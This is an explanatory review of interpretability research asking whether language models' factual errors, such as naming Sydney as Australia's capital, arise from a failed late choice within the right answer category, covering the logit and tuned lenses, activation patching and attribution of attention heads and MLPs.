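# Right category, wrong instance: do language models' factual errors come from a failed late choice?

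## How a model's predictions can be read before the last layer

A language model is a program that continues a text. At each step it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and adds one of the more likely tokens to the text. A model that continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" makes a factual error, which research papers often call a hallucination.

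A simple fact has a subject (Australia), a relation (has capital) and an answer (Canberra). The relation set contains every answer that would fit the relation for some subject. "Sydney" is the wrong answer for Australia, but it belongs to this set because it is the capital of New South Wales. "Kangaroo" would be a different kind of error because it is outside the set.

Current models still make many factual errors. In late 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, with 68% of the questions right. The model scored 46 on the test's index, where right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and refusals have no effect, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly.

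A model computes its prediction in a series of layers. Errors like Sydney suggest that the layers may first narrow the prediction to the relation set and only later favour the correct member over the others, a step called instance selection below. The error would then arise late, when the model has narrowed the prediction to cities as usual but fails to choose the right one. To test this, researchers need to see a prediction while it is still forming.

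### What a layer does

The model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position in the text. Every layer reads these vectors and adds something to each of them. The running total at one position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describe the step at layer ℓ with an equation that comes down to this:

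h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h is the residual stream, a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and m is the output of its MLP. An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time, and the MLPs store much of the model's knowledge. In the Australia sentence, the prediction comes from the last position, "is", which is one position after "Australia". Information computed at "Australia" can therefore affect the answer only if an attention head copies it to "is".

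After the last layer, L, the model normalises h(L) and multiplies it by an output matrix W. The result is one score per token, the logit, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Since layers only ever add, the final logits can also start from any earlier layer:

final logits = norm[ h(ℓ) + everything that layers ℓ+1 to L add ] · W

### The logit lens

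The cheapest way to get an intermediate prediction is to leave out what the later layers add:

logit lens at layer ℓ = norm[ h(ℓ) ] · W

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this in *interpreting GPT* (2020), using OpenAI's GPT-2. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech, then better guesses that were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. One example resembles the Sydney error. After the words "model with 175", in a passage about a model with 175 billion parameters, an intermediate layer ranked "million" first, but the final layers changed the top prediction to a comma.

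It is a little surprising that the output matrix can decode vectors from earlier layers. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out the same computation, but the output matrix could not then decode the intermediate vectors. nostalgebraist attributes the method's success to the additive design, which makes it easy for a layer to keep the format unchanged, and to the usual penalty on large weights during training, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

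The logit lens works relatively well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it often gave no usable predictions on other open models. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. They identify two causes. The later layers may add a vector that is, on average, far from zero, and the lens omits this average even though the network relies on it as a constant. The format of the residual stream also changes with depth, so the output matrix decodes early states incorrectly.

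They also found that the logit lens is biased. Averaged over a large body of text, it gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did and others less. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

This bias matters a good deal for the Sydney hypothesis. If the lens undervalues city names in a model's middle layers, whatever the prompt, the probability of cities will seem to surge near the end. A reader of the plot will then mistake an effect of the decoder for a late narrowing to the category. The lens is even less reliable in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that most of the logit lens's top guesses there came from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. This is probably because tens of thousands of tokens fall into that group, so a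 decoder that cannot decode the state will mostly pick from it.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy is a small learned correction for each layer, a matrix A(ℓ) and a constant vector b(ℓ), which they apply before decoding:

tuned lens at layer ℓ = norm[ A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ) ] · W

They leave the model unchanged and fit A and b on ordinary text to minimise the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. This trains the lens to match the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If they had trained it on true answers, the correction might have learned facts that the model lacks, and Canberra could have appeared in the readout without any basis in the model.

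The correction makes a large difference to the readings. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares both lenses on about 205,000 tokens in a twelve-layer model, counting how often the top guess was correct. After the first layer, the logit lens scored 3.0% and the tuned lens 9.0%. After the sixth, the scores were 8.6% and 16.2%, and after the last, both were 39.0%. Because the model and its states were the same for both lenses, any statement that a fact "appears at layer 8" depends on which lens was used.

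The training target has a drawback, though. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the two lenses on prompts where the model has to go through an intermediate idea. In one prompt, the model had to go through the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". The logit lens showed Mars and then red in the upper layers, with uninterpretable fragments in the layers below. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from well before the middle of the network, and Mars appeared only at lower ranks. They think the tuned lens picks up early signals about what kind of token is coming and, from then on, shows the most likely token of that kind.

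This is a problem here because "the right kind of token, with a default choice filled in" nearly describes the Sydney error, so a tuned lens could produce the pattern by itself. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's whole advantage came from the constant b(ℓ), which is the same for every prompt. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports a more favourable result. It found that the tuned lens's early predictions are mostly very frequent words, and this result held after a check for bias from training the correction. The two findings are hard to reconcile for the earliest layers, so it seems safer to put little weight on what either lens shows there.

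### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect lens would show only which tokens can be recovered from a state, not whether later layers use them. Barez and colleagues note that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. A model can also rely on information that never reaches the top of a readout.

Activation patching tests for use. A researcher replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run and looks at what happens to the output. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a browser tool for people without a research background, explain the procedure with three runs:

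- The source run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and gives "Paris".
- The target run processes "The Colosseum is in" and gives "Rome".
- The patched run processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and one position the researcher inserts the vector from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, the inserted vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts; otherwise, the difference was elsewhere.

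A demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues shows why it is worth moving a state into another prompt as well as reading it with the logit lens. At layer 20, on the word "Tower", the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Someone with only the lens would have concluded that the state held the country more than the city. But when the researchers moved the same state into the Colosseum prompt, the completion changed from Rome to Paris.

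A patch that changes nothing is weaker evidence, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Barez and colleagues raise this problem for the related method of erasing information from a state. Each patch also tests only the layer and position that the researcher picked, so a proper experiment sweeps across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens, erased them one at a time at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, and measured how much the model's output changed. Directions with a larger effect on the lens tended to have a larger effect on the model's output too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This causal test shows that the tuned lens generally draws on features the model uses, but finding out whether the model uses "Canberra" in a given sentence still requires a patch.

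### Category mass and instance share

The hypothesis treats finding the category and finding the answer as separate achievements, so it needs a number for each. Take an intermediate prediction at layer ℓ. The category mass C(ℓ) is the total probability that it gives to the members of the relation set. The instance share s(ℓ) is the part of that mass that goes to the correct answer:

s(ℓ) = probability of the correct answer at ℓ ÷ C(ℓ)

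It follows directly that

probability of the correct answer at ℓ = C(ℓ) × s(ℓ)

This holds by definition whenever C is above zero, so it is not evidence for or against any claim. It separates two reasons the right answer might become more probable. The model may be assigning more probability to cities in general, or more to Canberra relative to other cities.

The table uses invented numbers to trace the Australia prompt through two imaginary 32-layer models. Model X's final prediction is Canberra, and model Y's is Sydney.

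| Layer | C (both models) | s, model X | Canberra, model X | s, model Y | Canberra, model Y | Sydney, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

Models X and Y look the same up to layer 20. After that, Canberra's share of C quadruples in model X but does not change in model Y, where Sydney takes most of the probability mass. Canberra's probability still rises from 0.12 to 0.18 in model Y because C rises. A plot of only the correct answer's probability would therefore make the failing model appear to be making progress.

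These numbers depend on where researchers draw the limits of the relation set and which tokens they score. Sydney counts in the table because it is a state capital. If researchers admit only national capitals, Sydney drops out, C in model Y falls to little more than Canberra's own 0.18, and the same wrong answer looks like a failure to find the category. Tokens matter because a lens reads only the next one, and many names are longer than that. Lincroft and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Researchers who score only the first token of a name cannot always distinguish members of the set, such as the capitals San José and San Salvador, which both begin with "San".

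### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis predicts that when a model gives a wrong answer from the right category, C rises through the layers much as it does for correct answers, but s does not make its usual late rise. Model Y fits this pattern. The hypothesis also implies something beyond the two curves. Information that singles out Canberra must be present in the model during the run that ends in Sydney, because without it the late layers would have no basis for the choice.

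**The information was never retrieved.** The model may not have learned the fact in training, or may have learned it but failed to retrieve it for this wording. The late layers then settle on whichever city is most likely on general grounds. This is the most troublesome rival explanation because it can produce exactly the curves of model Y, so C and s can't distinguish it from a failed selection. An intervention might distinguish the two. If the same model gets Australia's capital right in another wording, a researcher can take the state at "Australia" from that run and patch it into the failing one. A switch to Canberra would mean that the late layers were able to select the right answer but lacked the information. If the answer stays at Sydney across a thorough sweep of such patches, a failure in the later steps becomes more likely.

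**The information was retrieved and then overwritten.** In this case s rises, then falls before the last layer. Canberra's share might be 0.60 at layer 20 and 0.15 at layer 32. The fault occurs late, as in the main hypothesis, but differs from it because the model had already reached the right answer instead of never settling on one.

A wrong instance may be more probable than the right one from early on. For example, a model could learn to associate Australia with Sydney because the two names often occur together. Sydney would then be more probable than Canberra from the first layer where cities have any noticeable probability, and the last layers would only widen the gap, so the error would not come from a failed late step.

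The choice of lens can affect which of these explanations seems right. A tuned lens tends to show the final output early, so when the model answers Sydney, the lens may show Sydney in early layers. This favours the last explanation and can hide a temporary prediction of Canberra. A logit lens has the opposite risk, because noise may hide an early lead for Sydney until the upper layers and make the error look later than it was.

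## Do predictions narrow from a category to one answer?

The explanation of the Sydney error assumes that a prediction normally narrows to the category before it reaches the answer. If it doesn't, an error can't come from a narrowing that stops at the category. The most detailed evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, which uses the tuned lens to track the predictions of four open models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B) through their layers.

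### The first guesses are common words

The researchers cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points, gave the models the beginnings and recorded the top-ranked token at every layer. They then sorted these tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of those early common-word predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common ranked first for only about one passage in ten after the first layer, and the model replaced nearly all of them later.

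So a prediction starts out as a word such as "the", not as "some city". Such a word is a sensible guess without context, since the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of all text. The researchers' explanation is that early layers have gathered too little context, and that the MLPs that store facts come later, in the middle of the network.

The tuned lens could have produced this result by itself. Frequent tokens dominate the KL divergence that its training minimises, so the lens might have learned good corrections only for them. The team ran two checks. First, they averaged each token's probability over many passages and found that the tuned lens's averages matched those of the final layer. A lens that ignored the passage and always gave the average final prediction would also pass this check, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Second, they retrained the lens after cutting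 the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a far rarer word. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

That makes a training bias unlikely, at least for this one word. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens's early advantage comes from a constant still counts against that conclusion, but the earliest readouts show no category on either account, because a constant can't hold the category of any particular prompt.

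The states may still contain the category. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026), a small study of a Mamba-2 model (a language model with a different design from the transformers discussed so far), reports that a classifier could tell what kind of fact a prompt asked for with 94% accuracy by layer 3. At that depth, the logit lens gave only fragments such as "undle", and related words such as "located" didn't appear until layer 27. But the classifier may have picked up only the wording, since a prompt about a capital can contain the word "capital". The correct capitals never ranked above third in this model's predictions, so the study can't show when a model settles on the right one.

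### Multiple choice: the options first, the choice later

The clearest narrowing in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* comes from tasks with a short list of permitted answers. These included MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, and SST, where the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. Each prompt contained four solved examples and then a new question. At every layer, the researchers recorded each valid option's rank among all the tokens in the vocabulary, then averaged these ranks over many questions.

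The ranks changed in two steps:

- **Option collection.** Usually within the first half of the network, all the valid options climbed from far down the vocabulary to the top few places.
- **Option choice.** In the remaining layers the options stayed near the top while their order changed. On MMLU the leading option kept switching, with some bias towards A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

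If the options are the relation set, collection resembles a rise in the category mass C, and choice resembles a change in the instance share s. The match is loose because a token's rank doesn't determine its probability. Still, in both the SST result and the Sydney case, one member of the set leads by default, and if the right answer is the other member, it has to overtake the default late.

To test this without the lens, the team used activation patching. They took the state at the answer position from an SST prompt and inserted it at the same layer into a run on an MMLU question. Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The switch happened near the layer where, according to the tuned lens, valid options first filled all the top places (four for MMLU, two for SST).

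The lens also predicted the switch well in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, but in Llama3-8B it placed the switch too late. The criterion required the top predictions to match the answer options exactly, and this model's matched them only roughly. On SST, "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the top predictions. On MMLU, only three of the four letters reached the top four at first, and sometimes one of the options was in lower case.

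The patching experiment shows when a model settles on a category of answers, but not when it chooses an answer within that category. The researchers counted whether the output was an MMLU option or an SST option, and the count would be the same if the model settled both the category and the answer in a single layer. To separate the two steps, an experiment needs two prompts that differ in both category and choice within the category, and an output that shows which of these differences the patch carried over.

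*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) did this with translation. One prompt led to the Italian word for one concept, and the other to the Chinese word for a different concept. The researchers patched states from the Italian prompt into the Chinese one, layer by layer:

| Layer of the patch | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | the Chinese prompt's concept, in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | the Chinese prompt's concept, in Italian |
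| 16 to 31 | the Italian prompt's concept, in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the state determined the language but not yet the concept. "Some Italian word" is a kind of answer and the particular word is an instance of it, although a language is not a relation set. This is probably the closest causal evidence that a model can determine the kind of answer before the specific answer.

A larger limitation of multiple choice is that the prompt shows the options. A model that has just read four examples labelled A to D can rank those letters highest without knowing anything about the subject. The prompt "The capital of Australia is" lists no cities, so the model would have to supply all the candidates from what it learned in training.

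The choice may also happen earlier than it appears to. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to predict which option the model would pick. The classifiers succeeded in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". At the answer position, they succeeded only in late layers. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order, the classifiers at the line break could still find the position of the winning option but not its letter, while the reverse was true near the answer.

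Wong and colleagues conclude that the model first picks an option by its content and later attaches the letter. A lens at the answer position would show a late choice between A, B, C and D, although the model had done much of the choosing earlier, at another position. When a model gets an MMLU question wrong, the error may therefore have occurred well before the layers where the ranking of the letters changes.

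### The depth at which recalled facts appear

Fact recall is closer to the Australia example because the prompt contains no options. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* uses facts from the MQuAKE dataset, with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in". For each token of a correct answer, it records the first layer at which that token reaches the top of the tuned lens's ranking.

One-token answers appeared at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, both of which have 32 layers. The first token of a longer answer appeared at about layer 25 in both models. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token appeared at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. This makes sense for a name like "New York City", because "York" is easy to predict once "New" is in the text. Determiners such as "the" appeared after only about five layers.

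The team suggests that the first token of a long name takes more computation because the model also has to prepare the rest of the name. A simpler reason may be that tokenisers tend to give common names a single token, so the one-token answers were probably also better known. Either way, these depths only measure when the right answer reaches first place. They can't show a narrowing, because they don't record whether other cities ranked near the top earlier.

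The same measurement is harder for wrong answers, because nobody knows in advance where they end. A model might continue "The capital of USA is" with "New York and it is awesome", or with "the best city in the world", which is not a recalled fact. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5, pick out the continuations that stated a wrong fact and mark where the fact ended. Later tokens still tended to need fewer layers than the first one. But unlike longer correct answers, longer wrong answers did not take more layers on average than one-token answers, so their first token did not need extra layers.

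The researchers suspect that recalling a wrong fact takes less computation than recalling a correct one. This would fit the hypothesis, because if the extra layers normally single out the right name, an error could be a name that ranked first without that step. It would fit the rival explanations equally well, since a model that never retrieved the fact, or that had always associated Australia with Sydney, would also have nothing to resolve in the late layers.

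The comparison also calls for caution because the right and wrong answers belong to different questions, and the wrong ones may contain more common names, which would rise early anyway. The measurement tracks only the name the model gave, so it can't show what happened to Canberra in a run that ended in Sydney. A better test would compare correct and incorrect runs on the same facts and track both names.

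### What changes in the later layers

If the last step is a choice among a few candidates, the late layers should make small changes that strongly affect the output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found roughly this in Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream, mostly on ten maths word problems. The additions shrank sharply around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers.

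Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers computed, but it harmed the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer. From about the midpoint, the logit lens's predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction and to share more of its top five tokens. They conclude that the second half mostly makes fine adjustments to the probabilities, using information already in the residual stream.

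A fine adjustment can decide the answer when two cities are nearly tied, or it can make a model more confident in a city that has led since the middle layers. The experiment doesn't distinguish these cases. Agreement in the top five was still growing in the second half, which suggests that the set of candidates was not settled before a final choice. Some of that growth may come from the logit lens, which decodes later states better than earlier ones.

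Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, studied the order in which the top tokens settle. For each place in the final ranking, they found the layer after which the token in that place no longer changed. In GPT2-XL, on 60,000 tokens of news text, the top-ranked token tended to settle first, then the second, then the third.

This result leaves open whether predictions narrow to one answer, because the study measures exact positions and not membership of a group. If predictions do narrow, a group of candidates should be in place before the winner, which the result appears to contradict. But the same five cities could stay in the top five for many layers while swapping positions, and none of those positions would then count as settled.

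The order is also fairly weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the places always settled in strict order, the average was 0.187. A GPT2-XL with random weights scored 0.082, so some of the order can't come from training. The researchers also left out every token whose first place settled in the last 15% of the layers. They did this to have enough layers left to study, but it favours cases where first place settles early.

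They propose that the model works on one place in the ranking at a time and that an internal switch moves it to the next. To test this, they took a state from a position in the text where first place had settled and inserted it at another position, many layers before first place would have settled there. First place then often settled at once. However, they had chosen pairs of positions with the same final top token, so the inserted state already contained the answer, and a general switch isn't needed to explain the result.

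One of their smaller results is more useful for understanding errors. When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, the second-ranked token was correct 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% if second place was still changing until the last layer. The model was predicting ordinary next words in news articles, not facts, but the result suggests that a stable second-ranked token deserves some attention.

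### Measuring the category and the instance separately

No published study appears to have tracked both C and s through the layers for right and wrong answers to the same kind of factual question, though several come close.

*HyperLens* (2026) describes decoding in eight models as "coarse to fine", based on readouts for a question about the most popular neural network architecture. In one model, the middle layers gave words like "I", "want" and "know". These have little to do with possible architectures, so "coarse to fine" describes something looser than narrowing from a category to one of its members.

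*MicroLens* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B on prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". For US cities, the state was readable at the last token before its capital in 92% of cases, typically at layer 23 of 34, compared with layer 27 for the capital. But Texas is an intermediate step towards Austin, not the category of capitals that Austin belongs to. The order also did not hold for cities elsewhere in the world, where the capital was readable no later than the country in 77% of cases. Even where the order is clear, the actual depths are uncertain, because at the word "Dallas", Texas was readable from layer 7 with one lens but only from layer 22 with the logit lens.

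A side result in *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) does include both levels. Chlapanis and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B sentences with the last noun removed and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's state into many separate features. The number of features that responded to several nouns from one broad category, such as social life or the senses, rose slightly after layer 15, then stayed flat until it jumped in the last layer. The number that responded to at least one noun, many of them specific to a single word, climbed from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. Chlapanis and colleagues suspect that the category features mostly help the model choose the theme of the sentence, and are less involved in choosing a specific word. But a theme is much broader than a relation set, and feature counts don't measure probability.

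Other studies fix the category in advance and measure only the instance. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) compares the right answer in the middle layers with up to eight other answers from the same relation. In a substantial fraction of failures, the right answer could be decoded ahead of all the others, but the model then gave a different one. This result is evidence about s, but the study does not measure C.

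*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) gives the most precise timing. Rana asked four open models 2,256 questions with 62 possible answers, all countries, cities, languages or sports. For each answer and layer, Rana averaged the model's states across all the questions to which it gave that answer, then matched each new question's state to the nearest average among answers of the same kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest average belonged to the model's eventual answer in 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The other three models had a similar one-layer jump. Across all four, the jump came between 47% and 71% of the way through the network.

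The jump marks the point where the model's answer becomes identifiable, whether it is right or wrong. Because the method considers only countries for a country question, it can't show when countries as a group become more likely than other words. The results suggest that the instance often emerges around the middle of the network rather than in the final layers, which leaves fewer layers for a separate category stage than the multiple-choice results imply.

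Rana also moved the states for questions answered wrongly from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1% of the errors. Near the end of the network, it corrected 83% to 97%, though a large change that late may write the answer directly into the output.

Rana classed an error as a near miss if the model could pick the right answer from four options. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's average typically ranked first or second in closeness for near misses, depending on the model, and fourth to eighth for other errors. In models where the typical rank was first, the state in the middle of the network was closer to the right answer than to any other in at least half of the near misses, as would be expected if the failure came late. In the other errors, the right answer seems never to have had much of a lead.

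## How a model combines category and subject to recall a fact

Readouts like Rana's show when an answer appears, but not which parts of the model produce it. If factual errors come from a failed late choice, some attention heads or MLPs must normally make that choice. Researchers have looked for these components by blocking parts of a model during fact recall and by measuring what each part adds to the answer.

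### From the subject to the last position

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the largest GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their account has three steps:

1. In the early layers, MLPs enrich the subject by adding many facts about it to the residual stream at its last token.
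2. Attention heads copy information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads extract the answer from the enriched subject and copy it to the last position.

To measure enrichment, they decoded the subject's state into tokens and calculated what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose to nearly half in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In GPT-2, switching off ten early MLPs in a row cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

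The evidence for the order comes from blocking attention a few layers at a time. Blocking the last position's attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%, and this effect occurred in later layers.

Extraction does more than copy the subject's top token. Where an attention layer's output ranked the answer first, the answer's average rank in the subject's own state was 999.5, out of about 50,000 tokens. A few very poor ranks could have inflated that average, but attention clearly promotes the answer past many other tokens. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers gave later attention layers the subject's states from early layers, before enrichment was complete, extraction fell by up to 50%.

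This route doesn't explain every answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer ranked the answer first for 68.2% of the prompts. This still happened for 30.2% of the prompts when attention to the subject was blocked, perhaps because information about the subject had already reached other positions.

Geva and colleagues think of the state at the last position as a query that retrieves the fact matching the relation. A model that worked this way would select among facts about Germany, such as Berlin, the Rhine and BMW, so it would not need to compare Berlin with other capitals such as London.

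*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) confirmed the order in four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, Agarwal took the state at the last position of a prompt about Japan's language and inserted it into a prompt about France's capital. When it was inserted in the middle layers, the model usually output "French", so the state carried the relation but not the subject. At the best layer for each model, this happened in 79% to 86% of cases, while the first prompt's answer, "Japanese", appeared in at most 11%. This goes further than the translation experiment with Italian and Chinese, because languages and capitals are relation sets. However, five of the eight kinds of prompt were about words, such as plurals and opposites.

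In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the relation began to control the output at layer 10 and the subject at layer 20. When Agarwal changed the state at the subject's own position in an early layer, the answer changed in 90% to 100% of cases. The same change at the last position altered the answer in only about 2.4%. Agarwal concludes that the model acquires information about the subject early but moves it to the last position late. So when one capital overtakes the others late in the network, it may be because information about the subject has just arrived, which wouldn't require the model to compare the candidates.

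### Measuring what each part adds

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined what happens at the last position in more detail, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They used direct logit attribution, which applies the idea of the logit lens to a single head or MLP. If the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor n, each component's contribution to the logit of "Berlin" is

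contribution of component c = (output of c ÷ n) · w(Berlin)

where w(Berlin) is the part of the output matrix W that gives Berlin's score. Because the residual stream is a running total, these contributions and that of the input token add up to the final logit.

Chughtai and colleagues also split each head's contribution by the position it came from. The output of a head is a weighted sum over earlier positions:

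output of head = Σ over positions k of (attention weight on k × what the head copies from k)

This made it possible to measure how much of a head's support for Berlin came from "Germany" and how much from "has the capital city of".

Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. A head may produce something that only a later MLP can use, and this won't show up as support for any word. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) argue that the method suits only components that affect the output directly.

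The researchers applied it to 106 short prompts covering ten relations and found four kinds of contribution:

- **Subject heads** take at least ten times as much of their support for the answer from the subject as from the relation. They raise facts about the subject, often regardless of the question. One head still raised "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from.
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They raise many members of the relation set, and the preferred members hardly depend on the subject.
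- **Mixed heads** draw on both. When the prompt asked which country the Colosseum is in, one such head added 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject and 0.30 from the relation.
- **MLPs at the last position** also raise the relation set as a whole, without favouring the right answer.

For example, given "England has the capital city of", the MLPs' output most strongly supported the cities Budapest, Oslo, Birmingham and Belfast, and London was not among the top fifty. The most important relation head supported London, but less than words such as "city" and "urban".

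To check whether relation heads ignore the subject, the team swapped the outputs of the top five between prompts about different subjects. The swap did not reduce performance on average for prompts about sports, but it slightly reduced the right answer's lead for prompts about countries.

All four kinds of contribution matter. Subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%, not counting a few components that lowered it. For capital cities, the loss (a measure of how improbable the right answer was) rose by 67% when the researchers removed the subject heads' direct contribution, and by 206% when they removed the relation heads'. Relation heads can matter more, even though they don't single out the right city, because they make cities likely answers in the first place. For the main nutrient in a food, however, removing the subject heads raised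 the loss by 191%, compared with 11% for the relation heads.

### How a sum can give the wrong capital

These contributions could produce an error. Suppose the prompt asks for Germany's capital, and the relation heads and MLPs raise London's score slightly more than those of other capitals because London is a common answer.

| Contribution | London | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| From the relation | 3.2 | 2.8 |
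| From the subject, at full strength | 0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **3.2** | **4.8** |
| From the subject, weakened | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Total with the weakened subject** | **3.2** | **3.1** |

At full strength, the subject's contribution puts Berlin well ahead of London. If it falls below 0.4, the answer becomes London. The answer is still a capital because the relation's contribution is intact, so the model can produce a wrong instance of the right category without a separate stage that compares the two cities and selects one.

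The sum also explains how the category mass C and the instance share s could move separately. Suppose the relation adds the same amount b to the logit of every member of the relation set. Because the softmax takes exponentials, this multiplies each member's weight by the same factor, e^b. The factor cancels when one member's probability is divided by the total for the set:

s after = s before

odds of the category after = e^b × odds of the category before

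where the odds are C ÷ (1 − C). The relation's contribution therefore raises C and leaves s alone. When the subject's contribution raises only Berlin, s increases. If the relation acts first and the subject's contribution later turns out weak, C rises while s stays low, as in the failing model Y. That gives a mechanism for the rival explanation in which the model never retrieved the fact. It also adds a possibility: the fact may be present at the subject's position, but the heads may not have moved enough of it to the last one.

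The Sydney error could arise differently, even if the subject contributes strongly. The relation would raise Sydney because it is a city, and subject heads might raise it too because it is Australian. One subject head in Pythia-2.8B raises a country's currency and cities along with its name. The MLPs' support for Birmingham suggests that the relation's contribution doesn't separate capitals from other cities very well either. To rank Canberra above Sydney, the model would need a contribution that specifically links Australia to its capital.

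Both explanations extrapolate from successful recall. Chughtai and colleagues used only facts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions, and it was usually first. They show that the sum normally favours the right answer, but testing whether a weak contribution from the subject causes errors requires runs in which recall fails.

### Does the question affect what heads take from the subject?

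If subject heads raise the same facts whatever the question, the relation can't act as the query that Geva and colleagues describe. Huang and colleagues looked for such a query in the same GPT-2 model. They trained a second model to write texts that produce nearly the same output in a given attention head. Whatever these texts share is probably what the output encodes.

They applied this to 25 heads in the upper half of the network that often contributed to recalled facts. Some outputs encoded only the relation, others encoded only something about the subject, and many heads switched between the two. The fact about the subject was often unrelated to the question. When a prompt asked who owned a product, for example, one head's output encoded that the product was related to audio. Huang and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the relation determined which fact a head extracted. This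 supports Chughtai and colleagues, although 25 heads are a small part of the model.

The model as a whole does use the question when it extracts facts about the subject. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts whose answer depends on a date and found that changing the relation changed which heads attended to the subject. Removing what the most relation-sensitive heads took from the subject could change the model's top prediction, so these heads helped produce the right answer. Each head may therefore extract much the same facts every time, while the question determines how strongly each head contributes. Chughtai and colleagues found a few examples of this, such as a head for facts about countries that attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city.

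The same study found that MLPs in the upper layers used the date to promote the answer that fitted the year. So MLPs can sometimes help select an answer from a relation set, though here the date was in the prompt.

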